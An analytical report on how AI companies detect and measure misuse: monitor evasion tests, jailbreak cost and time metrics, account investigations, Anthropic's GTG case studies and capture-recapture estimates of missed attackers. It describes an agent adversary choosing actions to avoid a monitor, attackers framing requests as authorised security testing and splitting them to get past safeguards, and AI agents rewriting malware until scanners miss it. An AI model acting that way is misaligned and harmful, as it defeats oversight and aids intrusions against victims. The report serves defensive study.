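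Aremu and colleagues propose making each monitor different in a way attackers can't copy. The company picks a secret random direction in the model's activations and trains the model so that harmful responses shift its activations in that direction. An attacker who knows the method but not the secret has to practise against a version with a different direction. Attacks developed this way escaped detection 37% of the time. But the same search escaped 68% of the time when it ignored the monitor, so an attacker would do better not to adapt to it. Judged by its worst result, the new monitor still beats the others, but by a much smaller margin than if it were judged by the 37%. The main tests used a small open-weight model, and the attackers could not query the monitor they were trying to beat.

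Tests of commercial models gave similar results. In *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tried automated attacks using 7,826 harmful requests. Both models blocked nearly all the attacks that used fixed disguises, and most of the attacks that succeeded kept adjusting to the model's responses.

This makes results on a fixed set of tests hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That doesn't show how often Astra would refuse someone who had studied it for a week. OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks to check that its fixes still work, and separately has testers look for new ones.

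Tests with adaptive attackers can also mislead if the attackers are weak. Pramod and colleagues had a language model reword their transcripts to get past a monitor, with up to five attempts each, and it succeeded on at most 5 of 40. The model could change the wording around the agent's actions but not the actions themselves. The researchers contrast this with SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of 40 attacks in which the agent is the adversary and chooses its actions to avoid notice. A monitor running on Claude Opus 4.6 failed to catch 20 of those attacks in any of ten trials. In November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published a case study of how the choice of attacks can undermine claims that a monitor is reliable.

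### Expert hours as a measure

Another approach is to have experts attack a model and record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that this time had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. The Institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

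The averages hide large differences. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads the Institute's red team, described a model that took about five hours to break for requests about biological weapons but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Davies attributes the improvements to companies' work on safeguards, and found that more capable models were not much harder to break.

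More recent figures show no clear further rise. By May 2026 the red team had found a universal jailbreak for cyber requests in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after about six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had identified, including tasks with several steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the Institute could not verify how well the final version of them worked.

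In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, instead measured how much money it costs to find a universal jailbreak. They combined known jailbreak techniques at random and counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. In July 2026, finding one cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. When experts chose the combinations, 385 of 500 were universal against Grok and 231 of 500 against Gemini. None of the 1,000 random or 500 expert combinations was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

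This is good evidence that the safeguards on Fable 5 and Sol are much stronger against common attacks, but weaker evidence that no universal jailbreak exists. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations. If the 1,000 random ones were a fair sample, then even though none was universal, about three in every thousand combinations could be, or some 300,000 in total. Timm and colleagues also left out methods that adjust to the model's responses, which have done best elsewhere.

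Expert hours are most useful for comparing successive models when the same team tests them to the same standard. They are less useful for estimating how long a criminal would need. When the AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes, model versions with some guardrails removed, and access to its monitors' reasoning. It also switched off some safeguards and enforcement during the tests. A criminal would have none of this help but may have months to work, and some of the work needs few human hours. In February 2026 the Institute described an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks even in the best-defended systems.

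The number of hours needed to break a safeguard also depends on what counts as success. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Under the hacker's definition, the model lasted days at most. The testers who found one serious bypass in about 1,700 hours on Anthropic's newer classifiers used a demanding definition, limited to weapons questions, so their figure can't be compared with the six hours for GPT-5.5.

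Testers also usually measure only the time until the first successful jailbreak. Once someone shares a jailbreak, other people can copy it in minutes, so six hours of work might serve one attacker or thousands. The harm then depends on how quickly the company notices and fixes the weakness. Some misuse needs no jailbreak, because the model will do each part of a task split into separate requests.

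Searching for an attack that works can expose the attacker. Anthropic's testers made 198,000 attempts in those 1,700 hours, or more than 100 an hour. The AI Security Institute's red team has sent a model thousands of automated prompts, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Someone who did the same from an ordinary account would generate many flagged requests and might lose the account before finding anything that worked.

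## From a flagged account to a ban

Companies ban far more accounts than people could investigate. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day, up from the 1.45 million Anthropic reported for the previous half-year. The totals cover bans for any breach of the company's terms, including use from unsupported countries. Software must make most of these decisions. A full investigation makes sense for a small number of cases, such as accounts that seem to work together or an attack whose victim needs a warning.

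### Leads and linked accounts

An investigation at Anthropic can start with a lead from inside or outside the company. A classifier flag gives investigators an account and a suspicious conversation, but they may not know who the user is or whether the attack is real. With an outside tip, they may know about the attack but not which account was involved. For example, a security company that has studied a break-in might pass on a network address, and investigators then have to search Anthropic's logs for anyone who used that address.

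Google and Microsoft have an advantage here because they already track state-backed hackers across their other products. In January 2025, Google's Threat Intelligence Group described how groups it already knew were using Gemini. Microsoft and OpenAI had done something similar in February 2024, when OpenAI closed accounts linked to five state-affiliated groups. Starting from known attackers makes false accusations less likely, but it won't find unknown ones.

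The next step is to read the stored conversations. Anthropic says none of its staff can by default read those of business customers using its Fable and Mythos models. A flag can give a small group of approved reviewers access to the text, and a log they cannot alter records each time one of them looks. A reviewer might find that the person probing a login page had earlier uploaded a signed contract for a security test, or a list of passwords from forty companies.

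Attackers often spread their work over several accounts, so investigators look for accounts that share a payment card, device or network address with the flagged one. A shared address is weak evidence if it belongs to a virtual private network (VPN), since hundreds of strangers may be using it. Investigators therefore also compare what the accounts do.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes how the company combined such clues about two groups of accounts that probably came from China. The users wrote in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs, and those in one group asked for comments in the voices of various Americans. A Chinese speaker living abroad might do any of these things innocently. The case became much stronger when the users uploaded a report on building social media accounts that escape detection, and when investigators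 found ChatGPT's text posted on X by accounts that looked fake. For the other group, OpenAI also traced links between X accounts, some of which had quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours of each other.

Attribution, or working out who is behind the accounts, is less certain. OpenAI judged that the first group was probably a social media team at a private company working for Chinese provincial governments. The second group's vocabulary suggested a connection to China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution the users worked for. Outsiders can check the public posts, but not the account data behind these judgements.

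A company can ban an account based on what the user did, without knowing who the user is. The user's identity matters more to the authorities, who need a suspect, and to victims, who want to know whether the intruder was after money or secrets.

### The ban and who hears about it

A company that bans the first account it finds may alert the attacker before it has found the others, but waiting to gather more evidence means knowingly letting the attack continue. When Anthropic discovered a large espionage campaign in 2025, it investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them. It also notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

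Notifying victims can matter more than banning the account, because an intruder who loses access to Claude still has any passwords they stole and any hidden way back into the network. Only the victim can change the passwords and search for the intruder.

Other AI companies need to know too, because the attacker may already have accounts with them. Microsoft promised in 2024 to notify other AI providers when it found attackers using their services. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, which lets it decide which cases to share. OpenAI says it publishes its threat reports partly because attackers work across several platforms.

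Anthropic's published account lists the steps its staff follow, whereas OpenAI's June report is organised around the actor, their behaviour and the impact. OpenAI placed the second Chinese campaign in Category One of the Breakout Scale, a measure of how far an influence operation spreads, because it stayed on one platform and drew little response. Google reports disabling attackers' accounts and using what it learns to strengthen Gemini's classifiers. None of these publications gives outsiders a representative sample of misuse. Anthropic said the cases in its September 2026 report were the most notable ones rather than typical ones, as CyberScoop noted.

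An investigation can also lead to new detection rules. After the espionage campaign, Anthropic expanded its detection and built better classifiers, which might automatically flag a method that investigators had first identified manually.

### What investigators lose without stored text

If a tip arrives on Thursday about an attack on Monday, investigators can search Monday's conversations only if the AI company kept them. Stored text also lets them connect requests that look harmless on their own. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might ask either question, but together they could be preparation for a break-in.

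Zero-retention contracts remove most of this evidence. Anthropic still keeps the results from its safety classifiers, and it may store prompts and answers where the law requires it or where it needs them to combat misuse. Investigators might therefore see that an account had set off a classifier forty times in one night without being able to read what the user had asked. If the classifier missed the misuse, they have even less evidence, because there is no text to check again with a better classifier. For ordinary consumer accounts, Anthropic can keep the text of a flagged conversation, and it may keep the classification scores for up to seven years.

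This is why Anthropic made 30-day retention a condition of using Fable 5. Another reason was to detect when someone was using a customer's stolen credentials. In a risk report quoted by Axios, the company called the requirement "a decision we believe will be unpopular with customers" and said it could hurt the business, especially if competitors did not follow.

Customers objected to the data retention requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing their data with Anthropic would conflict with privacy rules, and that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of them. Customers told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal documents, drug-safety reports and similar material. When they add another company that stores such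 data, they must also notify all their own customers and rewrite contracts.

Anthropic replied that it had never trained on business customers' data without permission and did not want the data for that purpose. It also pointed to automatic deletion after 30 days and limits on who could read the text. These are good answers to the fear that Anthropic would misuse the data, but they do not help a bank that is not allowed to hand it over. Keeping the logs in the customer's own cloud storage avoids that problem, so both Anthropic and OpenAI moved to such designs.

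The change also moves much of the investigation to the customer. Anthropic's version entered public testing in November 2026. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when the system detects a threat, it produces a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team collects. The case contains no prompts or answers, and staff at Anthropic and the cloud company cannot read the underlying conversations. Amazon runs the detection system on Bedrock, and Google runs it on its own cloud.

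A customer's security team may judge a case better than Anthropic could, because it can ask whether a colleague had permission to test a login page. But the team sees only its own company's traffic. If a thief used keys stolen from three companies, three teams might each investigate only part of the attack. Somebody would still have to connect the cases, and Anthropic's investigators could not do that by reading the conversations.

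OpenAI makes more of the decision itself. It can act against an account based on an alert's category and severity, and a customer who thinks it made a mistake can appeal. If the customer doesn't share the text, OpenAI may have to decide on a ban without reading it.

### The 832 accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail to identify the attackers' techniques. In the second half of 2025 alone, Anthropic banned more than 1.4 million accounts, though most of those bans may have been unrelated to hacking.

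For each account, the researchers summarized what the user had done and matched the actions in the summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage, such as getting into a network or stealing data. They recorded 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics. The median account used 16 techniques.

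Most of the attackers wanted help with preparation. About 67% used Claude to develop malicious software and 65% to disguise files or code. Only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or going from one compromised computer to others on the same network. Attackers may do that work without Claude, or Anthropic may be worse at catching it, and the data are consistent with both explanations.

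The sample also affects what the study can show about products. Guru and colleagues found that 80% of the attackers misused Claude Code, and that risk scores hardly differed between users of the chat service, the API and coding agents. But a coding session produces a detailed record of commands, which makes it easier to match to the catalogue. A chat user who asked three vague questions and then attacked someone might never have entered the study.

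### Why the risk scores are added

Guru and colleagues gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) from 0 to 100. It has three parts:

ARiES = threat profile + model's contribution + impact

The first part, the threat profile, covers who the attacker appears to be, including their intent and skill. The second measures how much the model contributed to the harm the attacker wanted, and the third covers the harm observed or possible. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack fails if any one is missing. But Guru and colleagues wanted to know which accounts deserved attention, even when one part was absent or unknown.

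Here are three invented accounts, with each part scored from 0 to 10.

| | Threat profile | Model's contribution | Impact | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who accidentally creates a self-spreading exploit | 0 | 9 | 8 | 17 | 0 |
| Criminal with working malware but no known victim | 8 | 8 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Minor fraudster who gets a little help | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |

Multiplication ranks the fraudster first and gives the other two a risk score of zero. Addition ranks the three in a more sensible order for an investigator, but the score no longer estimates whether an attack will succeed.

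The impact score also depends on what investigators find out. If they later identify the criminal's victim, the score goes up even though the criminal has done nothing new.

Guru and colleagues call the use of Claude for lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker, but this result is at least partly built into their scoring. Accounts that used Claude this way averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for the whole sample, and the researchers say lateral movement is among the activities that carry the most weight in the score. They did check for this kind of circularity with technical skill, and removing skill from the score barely changed the ranking of the 832 accounts (rank correlation 0.96).

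### Why counting techniques missed the worst attacker

The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk attackers used a similar number of techniques, and several low-risk ones used more than 30. Across the whole sample, the number of techniques had a correlation of only 0.27 with the risk score, so it accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores.

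GTG-1002 stood out because it had built software around Claude Code that let the model carry out many stages of an attack by itself. The model ran commands, examined the results and chose what to do next. ATT&CK has entries for the individual steps but none for an AI agent that links them together. So someone who asks for 30 scripts over a month and runs each by hand can have the same list of techniques as someone whose agent carries out all 30 steps in an afternoon.

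Anthropic says it is developing ways to detect this kind of automation and is talking to MITRE about extending the catalogue. The argument for doing so is convincing, though it rests heavily on one case. Anthropic also scored GTG-1002 knowing that the group had broken into government systems, but a useful warning sign would have to identify such a group before anyone knew the outcome.

### The rise from 33% to 56%

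The share of attackers with scores of medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months of the study to 56% in the second six months. Guru and colleagues conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing and that their actions carry more risk.

The study provides little support for the first claim. Its sample size depends on how many attackers Anthropic caught and documented well, so it cannot show how many attackers there were. The second claim is more plausible, but the same selection could produce a rise even if the attackers had not changed.

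Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 500 higher-risk attackers use Claude in each half-year. In the first half, Anthropic catches and documents 20% of each group, which gives 200 low-risk and 100 higher-risk accounts, so 33% are higher-risk. Then its detectors get better at finding serious attacks. In the second half, it still documents 20% of the low-risk group but 51% of the higher-risk group, or 255 accounts, so the higher-risk share rises to 56%.

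Selection could explain the whole rise only if higher-risk attackers became about two and a half times as likely to enter the sample, relative to low-risk ones. That is a big change, but Anthropic improved its detection during the study. In November 2025, early in the second half of the study, it announced that it had improved its classifiers after the espionage campaign. Better investigations could also have raised the scores of the accounts Anthropic caught, by finding victims it would previously have missed.

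Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise, but they also point to a change in what attackers asked for. Searches for accounts on a victim's network became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while requests to develop attack tools fell by 12%. This fits their view that attackers are using AI more during live break-ins. But the figures come from the same sample, and the same pattern would appear if detectors had become more sensitive to live break-ins.

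The problem could get worse in later studies. Anthropic has since expanded its classifiers and probes to catch the techniques associated with high scores, so it should expect to find more high-scoring accounts even if attackers stay the same. The cleanest test would be to run one unchanged set of detectors on traffic from both halves of the year, but Anthropic can't do this where it has already deleted the conversations it did not flag. It could still limit the comparison to accounts found by detectors that did not change during the year.

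## What the published misuse cases show about detection

Anthropic uses the label GTG, short for Generative Threat Group, for the groups of attackers it tracks. It has described three of them, GTG-1002, GTG-20006 and GTG-10007, in enough detail to examine how long each operated and how much harm it did before Anthropic stopped it. The company has explained how it noticed the attack only in the case of GTG-1002.

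### GTG-1002

A Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, ran the 2025 espionage campaign, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A human operator chose a target, and the group's software split the attack into small jobs for separate copies of Claude. In Anthropic's example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and getting into a network, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in.

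Anthropic has not published the date the group began. The best evidence is testimony from a congressional hearing in December 2025, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, said the company detected the campaign within two weeks of the "first confirmed offensive activity". Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025, so the first confirmed attack probably happened early that month. The group may have been using Claude for longer, since it had to build its software first and Anthropic may not have been able to confirm the earliest attacks.

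Graham said that one of Anthropic's automated systems set off the human investigation, but did not say which. The systems include cyber classifiers and YARA rules, which search for patterns typical of malicious software. Anthropic's written account attributes the detection to the "sustained nature of the attack", so Anthropic probably detected the group from a pattern of activity rather than from one obviously harmful request.

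When a member of Congress asked why detection took two weeks, Graham replied that the attackers had hidden where their traffic came from, split the work into pieces that looked harmless, and told Claude it was helping with an ethical security test. They had also spread the pieces over many accounts.

An earlier attacker had used the same cover story. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes an extortionist who may have hit at least 17 organisations in a month, and who gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions that presented the work as authorised security testing. Anthropic then began developing a classifier for this kind of activity, but it has not said whether the classifier was running in September or helped to catch GTG-1002.

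Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins, though the victims included major technology companies and government agencies. In its example of a database theft, Claude needed two to six hours to copy the data and sort it by intelligence value, so two weeks was long enough for many thefts. Anthropic also found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. Those teams could have stayed inside the victims' networks without Claude, so banning the accounts, which took ten more days, may have done little to remove them.

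Claude's mistakes also limited the damage. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) suggests that such errors may explain the low success rate. If so, the small number of victims doesn't show that two weeks is fast enough, because a more reliable model could have broken into more of the 30 networks in the same time.

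In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, Lee considers two weeks quick for such a complicated case but too slow against automated attackers. Lee cites a speed of thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic had already corrected to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The argument still holds at the lower speed because the thefts took hours.

### What outsiders could not check

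Many security researchers were unimpressed by Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, mainly because it contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as the network addresses it came from or the digital fingerprints of its files, that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Murray points out that without them, defenders could not tell whether they too had been victims. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* contrasts this with the security company Volexity, which published indicators with its report on another China-linked group.

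Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to share them with the general public. This would have helped the organisations that received them, and Anthropic also notified the victims it knew about. But published indicators would have been most useful to victims it had missed, and they might have shown how much of the campaign it had failed to find.

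Anthropic published indicators with its September 2026 cases. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, counts this as an advantage over OpenAI's reports.

Critics also questioned how much of the work Claude had done. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, objected that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which ordinary tools could have done as well. Klein acknowledged that people had built the software, which was the hardest part, and said that an operator had to review Claude's findings before the attack moved on. But Klein estimated that without Claude, the same campaign would have needed a team of about ten.

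Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, wondered why Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. If she is right, their detection is weak evidence of how well Anthropic can catch attackers who want to stay hidden. But the group disguised its traffic and spread its work over many accounts, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted attention.

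### GTG-20006 and GTG-10007

Anthropic disclosed both of the other operations on 10 September 2026, in a report on misuse it had disrupted since December 2025.

GTG-20006 is a Russian-speaking espionage group. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard. Martin notes that Western intelligence agencies have attributed Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It stole email records from at least eight, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. It also stole a software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it.

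The group's AI agents tested its malware against security products and rewrote any that was detected until the products no longer recognised it. This weakens one of the main ways victims notice an attack. It also makes monitoring by the AI company more important, because the agents use the company's model to do the rewriting. The group also registered its own devices in victims' cloud systems, and banning its Claude accounts would not remove those devices.

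Anthropic does not say how it found GTG-20006. In July 2026, Microsoft published a report on one of the group's methods, taking over hotel Wi-Fi to send guests to pages that installed malware. Anthropic mentions that report but doesn't say whether it had already found the group by then. The discovery could have come from Anthropic's own monitoring, an outside tip or both.

GTG-10007 is a group of Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were undergraduates. The group targeted about 50 organisations. It took students' personal data from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. It also ran AI agents around the clock to search for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. One of these automated searches produced more than a dozen possible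 flaws in one month, so the group must have had access to Claude for at least about a month.

| | GTG-1002 | GTG-20006 | GTG-10007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of activity | Not stated; first confirmed attack within two weeks before detection | Not stated | Not stated |
| What exposed it | An automated system, followed by a human investigation | Not stated | Not stated |
| Date of detection | Mid-September 2025 | Not stated | Not stated |
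| Shortest duration the evidence allows | Not clear | Several days | About a month |
| Harm before the ban | A handful of break-ins; access probably passed to other teams | Stolen email, identity records and drone software | Stolen personal data; working exploits |
| What Anthropic did afterwards | Banned accounts over ten days, warned victims, improved classifiers | Disrupted the operation and published indicators | Banned accounts and added monitoring |

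The month it took to catch GTG-10007 is worrying because Anthropic had improved its detection after GTG-1002. GTG-10007 was harder to catch, however, because much of its work consisted of studying copies of products in its own lab, which legitimate security researchers also do. Banning the group doesn't remove any exploits it kept or fix the flaws they use.

### OpenAI's and Google's cases

OpenAI's cases from 2025 look much less dramatic. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, whose activities included hacking, scams and influence operations. Its main finding was that attackers were adding AI to methods they already used. It found no evidence of new tactics, or that its models had given hackers offensive abilities they could not have got elsewhere.

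In one case, ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's openly malicious requests, so the developer asked for pieces of code that also have innocent uses and probably put them together elsewhere. OpenAI says a good deal of misuse falls into this "gray zone", so its investigators look for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single requests. Even when they find the right account, they often can't see what the person did with the answers.

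The same problem affects estimates of harm. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that may have been taking thousands of dollars a day. That figure comes from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not verify it.

Another of the 2026 cases shows how little of an operation a company may see. OpenAI banned one ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, but it refused. Later status reports that the user asked ChatGPT to edit suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. They also described a wider effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake social media accounts, which a count of OpenAI's bans would record as a single account.

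Royal Hansen, a Google vice-president for security, told the House Committee on Homeland Security in December 2025 that government-backed attackers had until recently used AI mainly for research, troubleshooting and writing. He said Google had since found malware in active use that calls on a language model while it runs, for example to write new malicious functions or disguise its own code. Hansen called this "still nascent".

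### Faster old methods or autonomous attacks

In most of the hacking operations Anthropic was describing by September 2026, AI carried out or coordinated the attack itself, which was quite different from what OpenAI had found in 2025. People still chose the targets and reviewed the results, but in several cases AI agents worked for hours or days with little supervision.

The two companies disagree less than this suggests, because OpenAI asked whether its models gave attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere, whereas Anthropic described who did the work. Anthropic also says that its 2026 cases relied on familiar methods such as phishing, stolen passwords and unpatched devices. Such methods can become much more dangerous when one person can use them on dozens of victims at once. GTG-10007 went beyond familiar methods, though, because its search for unknown flaws produced new ways into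 widely used products.

The difference probably comes more from the products the attackers used than from the passage of time. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 a few weeks before OpenAI published its October 2025 findings, so time can't explain all of it. In OpenAI's hacking cases, the attackers got code from ChatGPT and ran it themselves, while GTG-1002 used Claude Code, which can run commands. Klein described the same shift among attackers who used Claude, who were copying and pasting from a chatbot in March 2025 and began to automate more of their work after Claude Code came out. The models were also improving during those months, so it is hard to separate the effect of a better model from the effect of a product that lets it run commands.

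The choice of cases also explains part of the difference. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones, and autonomous attacks were more novel than phishing emails. Among the 832 banned accounts it had studied earlier, most attackers wanted help with preparation. Autonomous attacks may also be easier to catch, because an agent that sends requests day and night leaves more evidence than a person who asks a few careful questions.

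The published cases are a selected sample, but the attacks they describe did happen. Anthropic's cases are therefore good evidence that several unconnected groups had learned to run largely autonomous attacks by 2026, though they are poor evidence of how common such attacks are. Google's testimony makes a real change over time more likely, because it compares what one company saw in different periods.

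### Why the cases give no detection rate

Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many operations a company caught and how many took place, and the published cases include neither number. Companies choose which catches to describe, and Martin notes that Anthropic's September 2026 report gave no broader figures on the scale of the misuse the company was detecting. Nobody knows how many operations went unnoticed. More case reports would not solve the problem, because a company can publish more cases without catching a larger share of attackers.

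The published cases also can't show how long misuse usually lasts before a company notices it, because they include only misuse that was caught. Suppose ten groups start using a model on the same day. The company catches five after 14 days, and the other five are still active after 200 days. If the company reports on the five it caught, the average time to detection is 14 days. Even among the published cases, the time varies. One hacktivist in Anthropic's September 2026 report worked for a month using stolen keys.

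Outside tips provide rare evidence of what a company's own systems missed. One of Anthropic's 2026 cases was a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, which used Claude to write material for a radio station's daily broadcasts. Anthropic first identified it after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence. Anthropic also found many accounts belonging to fraudulent North Korean IT workers by following up public reporting, then found more through private exchanges with partners. If a company recorded how many attackers only outsiders found, and how many both it and outsiders found, it could estimate how many neither had found.

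### Estimating the misses from two channels

Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. Later they make a second catch and check what share of it is marked. If 30% of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about 30% of all the fish.

Here is the same calculation with invented figures for attackers who use one company's model in a year. The company's own monitoring finds 60 of them. Outside investigators, working separately, find 40, and 12 attackers appear on both lists. The company therefore found 12 of the outsiders' 40, or 30%. If it was equally good at finding everyone else, its 60 attackers are 30% of the total, and the total is 200. In general:

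estimated total = (found by first channel × found by second channel) / found by both

These figures give an estimated total of 60 × 40 / 12 = 200 attackers. The two channels found 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different attackers, so they missed an estimated 112. The company alone detected an estimated 30% of attackers, and the two channels together detected 44%.

The estimate depends heavily on how many attackers appear on both lists. It would be 300 with 8 instead of 12, and 150 with 16. A few chance discoveries could make that difference, so a company should publish a range along with the estimate.

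The method assumes that the two channels are independent, meaning that one is equally likely to find an attacker whether or not the other does. In practice, both are likely to catch careless attackers, such as someone who reuses an email address and sends thousands of crude requests, while a patient professional may escape both.

Suppose there are really 200 attackers, half of them careless and half careful. Within each half, the two channels find attackers independently, but both are much better at finding the careless ones. The overlaps in this invented example are rounded to whole people.

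| | Actual number | Found by company | Found by outsiders | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless attackers | 100 | 55 | 36 | 20 |
| Careful attackers | 100 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| All attackers | 200 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

The company still finds 60 attackers and the outsiders 40, but now 20 attackers are on both lists. The formula gives 60 × 40 / 20 = 120, well below the true total of 200. Together, the company and the outsiders have found 80 attackers, so the company would conclude that 40 had escaped when 120 actually had. Of those 120, 91 are careful attackers, who may well be the most dangerous.

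Tips cause a similar error if the company counts every confirmed tip as a discovery by both channels, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If an outsider's report leads the company to an attacker's account, the attacker should count only as the outsider's discovery, unless the company's monitoring had also flagged the account without the tip.

The estimate can also be too high. Anthropic says it often stops influence operations while they are still preparing their material. Outsiders can never find those operations, so the overlap is smaller than it would be if the channels were independent. The overlap also shrinks if nobody realises that two names refer to the same group. Proofpoint and Volexity, for example, used different names for Chinese-speaking hackers whose activity overlapped with accounts that OpenAI banned in 2025. In at least one case, the email address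 behind a ChatGPT account was reportedly also used to send phishing messages, which made the match easier.

Outsiders must also establish that an attacker used the company's model. Volexity concluded that the group it studied was using language models from the group's nonsensical decisions, its pace and the variety of its campaigns. But Volexity cautioned, as The Stack reports, that no single piece of evidence could prove this. If outsiders include attackers who never used the company's model, the second list grows but the overlap does not, so the company would seem to have missed people who were never its users.

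## Reporting a flaw: disclosure programmes, their scope and their terms

In a hypothetical example, a security researcher finds a way to word requests that gets two companies' chatbots to answer detailed questions about dangerous pathogens. The researcher wants both companies to block the method before anyone misuses it, and would like to eventually publish the work and get some credit.

### From submission to publication

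A researcher who finds a flaw first has to work out where to report it. A developer may have two or three addresses for different kinds of problem, and *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels. The paper compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and public databases of AI failures. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Many people post their jailbreaks on social media instead, which the paper attributes partly to confusion about how to report them.

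Once a report arrives, the company's staff try to reproduce the flaw. This is harder than with a software flaw, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Brown and Jaycox (2024) write in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that Google's staff sometimes can't reproduce a flaw even from a well-written report with a screen recording. They then can't tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the flaw appears only about once in a hundred attempts.

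If a jailbreak works with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that staff see nothing in n attempts is:

chance of missing it = (1 − p)ⁿ

A company can save a lot of work by accepting only reliable flaws. If a jailbreak works half the time, staff have a 97% chance of seeing it work within five attempts. If it works 1% of the time, they would still have a 37% chance of missing it after 100 attempts, and would need about 300 to bring that down to 5%. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, accepts a prompt injection only if it works at least 50% of the time. But an attacker doesn't need to succeed that often. A hidden instruction that works 5% of the time, sent to 1,000 people's AI agents, would hijack about 50 of them.

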